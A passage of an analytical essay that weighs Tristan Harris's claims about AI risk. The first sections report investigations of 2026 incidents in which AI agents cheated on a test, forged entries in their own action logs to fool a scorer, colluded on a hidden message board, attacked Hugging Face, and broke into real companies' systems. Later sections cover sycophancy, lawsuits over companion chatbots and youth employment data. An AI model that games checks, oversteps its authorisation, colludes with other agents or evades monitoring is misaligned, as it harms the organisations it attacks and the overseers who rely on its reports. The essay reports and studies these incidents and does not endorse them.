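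Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had set up a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

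The agents were trying to pass the test and had quickly found a way to obtain the proof by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to examine their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about it. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, calls the attack an "offshoot" of the cheating in his own summary of the findings. OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents expected, so they did not need the attack even to cheat.

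Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One justified going ahead with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". However, one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to insert false entries, all of which seemed to be small trials. These agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. In one of the clearest examples, an agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description.

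Harris described an AI that protects itself, but some of these agents agreed to end their own runs, or to risk failing their own tasks, to get information for the others. One decided it was rational to "sacrifice" itself while it still had most of its budget left. This is hard to reconcile with self-preservation as a general drive. It is still worrying, because relying on one AI agent to report another's misconduct assumes that they will not side with each other.

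The investigators had about 1,300 very long records to examine and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found that it tended to interpret other agents' conduct charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not study the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

### Claude on the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. All four happened in exercises from the same outside supplier. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it real access.

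Anthropic first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that everything it saw was simulated. In September Anthropic changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the model's own account. It now blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning that led the models to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet.

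Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof.

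Other models responded better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so all four incidents were cases of reckless pursuit of a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model again took unauthorised actions, so the wrong configuration was not the only problem.

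In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret. A commentary on the 5.1 models' system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, still lists signs of misalignment in Mythos 5.1 when it is trying to finish a task.

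### From "sometimes misbehaves" to "uncontrollable"

If "uncontrollable" means that developers cannot guarantee how a model will behave, Harris has good evidence. Developers train a model and then test it to find out how it behaves, rather than writing out its behaviour as rules. Anthropic saw no warning in its pre-release tests of misconduct as serious as Mythos 5's. Clear instructions did not prevent the cheating at OpenAI. People were also slow to notice problems. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and Anthropic did not find a January incident until August.

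Harris attributes the problem to AI's generality, since a system that can devise its own strategy for any task can also devise one its owner would forbid. This explains the 2026 incidents better than his claims about self-preservation do. An agent that has no goal beyond finishing its task can still do serious damage if breaking into a company looks like the way to finish it.

But people did stop these systems. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI deactivated the research model. Both developers had switched off safeguards against hacking for the tests. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, though one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. METR also examined agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report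 (February–March 2026)*, the agents could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them robust enough to survive a determined effort to shut them down.

Companies already employ people whose behaviour they cannot guarantee, and they manage this by limiting access and checking work. The same approach can work for AI as long as the checks keep up with the models. Keeping up is becoming harder. METR's investigators, for example, needed one of the models involved to help them read the records. Their assessment of what agents could do also predates the July break-in, and the models have improved since.

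The evidence therefore better supports calling AI "unreliable, and sometimes dangerous" than "uncontrollable", which weakens Harris's reply about China. Anthropic hasn't adopted his conclusion, but in the system card for its 5.1 models it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. It also supports a coordinated and verifiable limit on the pace of frontier development, to give safety research time to catch up. This is close to the remedy Harris wants, and people can support it without believing that control is impossible.

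## What has been observed of harm to users and workers

Harris told Bartlett that people don't have to believe in the "sci-fi level risks" to worry about AI, because other harms have already begun. He talked mostly about chatbots that replace human company and employers who stop hiring beginners. The evidence on both comes from surveys, court filings and payroll records.

### From attention to attachment

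Harris says social media companies raced for people's attention and chatbot makers now race for their attachment. Someone who tells a chatbot about their life gets more personal answers, which encourages them to tell it more. The chatbot tends towards sycophancy, agreeing with its users and flattering them, and it often ends a reply by offering to do something else. Harris calls these offers "chatbait", a term he credits to a writer at The Atlantic. This all makes users less likely to switch to a competitor. Harris thinks it also gives the company a reason to distance users from other people.

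That last step is the weakest, because a company loses money when a customer leaves for a rival chatbot, but not necessarily when the customer spends time with friends. In 2025 companies sold chatbots mainly by subscription, and a subscriber who talks for ten hours pays the same as one who talks for one hour but costs more to serve. Harris concedes in The Singju Post's transcript that chatbots were not yet optimised for advertising and engagement, though he points out that high usage impresses investors. He says it would be a catastrophe if OpenAI turned to advertising.

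OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations, and that it would keep advertisements away from topics such as mental health. It also said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Harris was right about where the business was heading. The promises matter, but OpenAI now earns more when people on those plans use ChatGPT more, which was not true when he spoke.

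The evidence is more direct for apps sold as companions. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used guilt, hints about what the user would miss, or similar pressure to stay. One app never did this, so companies can choose to leave this pressure out.

Harris also says that OpenAI designed its GPT-4o model to be sycophantic. OpenAI said that an update in April 2025 had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and it withdrew the update within days. By that account the flattery was a mistake, but it supports Harris's broader point, because the ratings showed that people like flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues confirmed this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). People who discussed a personal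 conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the model more highly and were keener to use it again.

### Did social media do what Harris says?

Harris's warning about chatbots relies on his claim that social media produced "the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime". American teenagers have become unhappier. In the US government's survey of high-school students, the share reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 42% in 2021, then fell to 40% in 2023. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) Harris praises, blames smartphones and social media, partly because the rise began as teenagers were starting to use them.

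Some of the best causal evidence for this view comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one US college after another. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that had Facebook with colleges that didn't have it yet. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. That would move a student from the 50th percentile of distress to about the 53rd.

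Other researchers find similar or smaller effects. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 teenagers and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with people who left for only one week, their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations if they left Facebook and 0.04 if they left Instagram.

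Haidt's side reasonably replies to the experiments that someone who quits Instagram alone still lives among people who use it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that college students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks by themselves, but would pay about $28 for everyone at their college to give it up together. An experiment on individuals can't detect harm that comes from other people's use. A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. Still, the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescent health across the population. Social media probably harms some teenagers, but nobody has established how much of their generation's unhappiness it explains.

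Harris's claim that feeds were enough to "wreck and break democracy" has less support. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2017) found that polarisation in the United States had grown most among the oldest people, who used the internet least. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found no measurable effect on polarisation. But in an experiment published the day Bartlett released the interview, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X for ten days. Participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. Ranking can therefore affect how partisans feel about each other, but a change this small doesn't show that feeds broke democracy.

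Harris cites lawsuits and Australia's ban for under-16s as signs of progress. The states' claims against Meta ended in the August 2026 settlement. Harris had imagined a lawsuit for trillions of dollars, modelled on the tobacco cases, which settled for $206 billion over 25 years. Meta's payment does not prove that Instagram caused the damage Harris describes, because companies also settle to avoid the risk of a trial.

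Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025, two weeks after the interview. Platforms that fail to keep under-16s from holding accounts face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents are not punished. By mid-January 2026 the platforms had shut about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 16, so the number of children affected must be much smaller. The figure also doesn't measure whether children stayed off social media or felt better without it.

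### Who uses chatbots as companions

Bartlett told Harris that one in five high-school students say they "or someone they know" have had an AI romance, and that 42% say the same of AI companionship. Both figures come from *Hand in Hand*, a 2025 survey of about 1,000 US students by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. The rates among students themselves could be much lower, because many students may be reporting the same classmate. If each student answered for themselves and ten friends, and the friends behaved independently, a true rate of about 2% would produce the one in five.

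Harris added that, according to Harvard Business Review, personal therapy had become the top use of ChatGPT. The article, by Marc Zao-Sanders (2025), ranked "therapy and companionship" first among uses of generative AI in general. Zao-Sanders based the ranking on posts on forums such as Reddit, where people are more likely to write about using a chatbot to get through a divorce than about using one to edit an email.

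*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI researchers and the economist David Deming, classified about 1.1 million conversations and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4% concerned games and role play. Therapy was therefore a minor use of ChatGPT in 2025, but 1.9% of the roughly 2.5 billion messages people sent each day would be nearly 50 million. The sample left out users under 18, the group Harris worries about most.

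Gallup has since surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. 404 Media reported in November 2026 that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, but those who treated AI as a friend reported more loneliness. This may be because lonely people turn to chatbots, because chatbots make people lonelier, or both.

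In a four-week trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Because participants decided how long to talk, the trial couldn't establish whether heavy use came before or after the loneliness and dependence.

### The court cases

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT first helped him with homework, then became his closest confidant and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. Harris recounts this as fact. He also says that staff of the Center for Humane Technology were expert advisers on the case, so he is not a neutral witness.

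OpenAI responded in court the week the interview came out. It denied causing Raine's death and said he had broken its terms of use, had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and had been directed by ChatGPT to seek help more than 100 times. A chatbot could repeatedly direct a user to help and still make things worse if it also presents itself as the one who really understands him.

Harris says that seven further lawsuits are about children who died by suicide or attempted it. Only one of the seven involved a minor, who was 17. Four were about deaths, and the other three alleged that ChatGPT had drawn adults into delusions or breakdowns. The problem is therefore broader than he suggests, and age limits would not have protected most of these people.

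Two days before the interview came out, Character.AI, a companion app that Harris also discusses, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. In January 2026 it agreed to settle several families' lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

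### Delusions

"AI psychosis" is a journalistic term, not a diagnosis. Harris uses it for people who come to believe during long conversations that their chatbot is conscious or that they have solved a major problem in physics or mathematics. He says he gets about ten emails a week from such people. He also repeats a story, which he heard through a board member of an AI company, about a professor whose wife thought he had gone off the deep end after nights of talking to ChatGPT. He and Bartlett then discuss a named investor's mental state based on his posts on X, which are not enough for a diagnosis.

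His explanation is sensible. When someone says something strange, their friends frown or ask questions, which helps them notice that the idea is mistaken. A sycophantic chatbot removes that check and gives them more arguments for the idea. Harris adds that intelligence offers no protection, and that psychedelic use and existing delusions raise the risk. He got this from talking to psychologists, and it may be right, but striking cases can't establish who is most at risk.

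OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Any service that large would have many users with psychosis even if it caused no cases, so the estimate is better evidence of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT than of how many it harms.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, and his colleagues searched the notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use had possibly harmed them, most often by feeding delusions. The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only cases where staff had mentioned chatbots in the notes. Chatbots probably worsen delusions in some people who are already ill, but it is not known how often they start delusions in healthy people.

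### The "13% job loss"

Harris told Bartlett that there had already been a "13% job loss" among young graduates in jobs exposed to AI. The number comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who study records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. After adjusting for changes affecting each firm as a whole, they found that by July 2025 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to employment of people the same age in less exposed ones.

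Harris's wording differs from this. The economists selected workers by age, not by whether they had a degree. They also found a relative fall, which isn't the same as a loss of jobs, particularly since it came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Harris's figure was also slightly out of date, because Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) had raised the estimate to 16% in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* two weeks before the interview's release. He did say that Brynjolfsson had told him the trend was continuing.

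The gap has since widened to 19%, according to the economists' summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (August 2026). They now use a simpler measure, which would have given 15% for July 2025, so the like-for-like increase is four points rather than six. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

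Older workers show no comparable gap. The full revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), reports that employment in the sample rose about 6% across all ages, and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Angelo wrote in the Fortune article on the interview that AI is "causing" the 13% decline, but the economists don't go that far. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. The 13% that Harris quoted adjusts for each firm's overall hiring, and estimates of this kind have become more sensitive to the choice of method since the economists improved their data.

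There are also good reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them. Young workers lost ground in jobs that depend on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on practice. This fits Harris's worry that law firms that stop hiring juniors will have trained no one to become senior lawyers.

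Remote work is a rival explanation for rising youth unemployment. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. The Stanford gap remains after controlling for remote work, but the two causes are hard to separate because jobs people can do from home also tend to be easier to automate. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this connection in discussing a 28% fall in junior hiring in French office jobs.

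### France and Canada

The French evidence resembles the American. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts are ending too, so this does not mean that 75,000 jobs are lost each year, but it leaves fewer openings for newcomers. Employment at firms that use AI intensively has changed little relative to other firms.

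Canadian researchers are more doubtful. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found little evidence that AI caused weak youth hiring, which also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), lists other possible causes, including the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change and the trade dispute with the United States. The Bank of Canada does find that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, without a matching rise in lay-offs, but it measures the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

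Lay-off announcements are weaker evidence than these studies. Angelo cites about 55,000 US job cuts linked to AI in 2025, roughly 5% of the 1.2 million that the same outplacement firm counted that year. Employers may also cite AI because it looks better than admitting to weak sales. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that firms sometimes blame AI for lay-offs they make for other reasons, and concludes that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

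### A billion jobs, immigration and NAFTA

Harris goes far beyond these findings when he warns of disrupting "a billion jobs" and of a billion people unable to put food on the table. He gives no source or date. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, and the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect almost 40% of jobs, or about 1.4 billion, including jobs in which it would make the worker more productive. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that only 3.3% of jobs, a little over 100 million, were in its most exposed category. A billion jobs might well change, but these estimates don't show that a billion people would lose their livelihoods.

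Harris's forecast is about AGI, though, so payroll data from 2025 or 2026 can't refute it. Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by pointing out that earlier machines made goods cheaper and created demand for new kinds of work. Harris replies that cash machines replaced only bank tellers, whereas AGI could learn any new kind of mental work faster than the people it displaced. He makes an exception for jobs where people value the human relationship itself.

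The effect on wages depends largely on whether some necessary tasks remain that only people can do. If some remain, they become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper, and wages can rise. If machines can do everything, people might still find work, but for no more than it costs to run the machine. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) models both possibilities. In some of its scenarios wages rise for years before collapsing, so early wage growth would not prove Harris wrong.

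Harris's comparison of AI with immigration is less helpful to his case. He describes AI as millions of "digital immigrants", an image borrowed from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, with Nobel-level ability and a willingness to work for less than the minimum wage. He says that anyone worried about immigrants taking jobs should worry far more about AI. But the US National Academies concluded in 2016 that immigration has little long-run effect on the wages and employment of native-born workers overall, though some groups, such as people who left school early, may lose out. One reason is that immigrants create work for others when they rent homes, buy food and start businesses. AI systems don't need homes or food, and the money they earn goes to their owners. Harris would have a better case if he stressed this difference instead of the resemblance.

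He also calls AI "NAFTA 2.0", after the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. He says the original moved factories to China and South-East Asia, although the agreement covered neither. His description better fits the surge in Chinese imports after about 2000. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that this competition eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. Autor and others later found that the hardest-hit towns had not recovered by 2019, although goods became cheaper nationwide.

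The China shock supports Harris's more modest point, that a country can get richer overall while some of its people are worse off for decades. Its losses were also hard to see in national totals, much as the Stanford economists find a widening gap for young workers while overall employment grows. But the China shock eliminated a few million American jobs over a dozen years, and it offers no basis for forecasting the loss of a billion.
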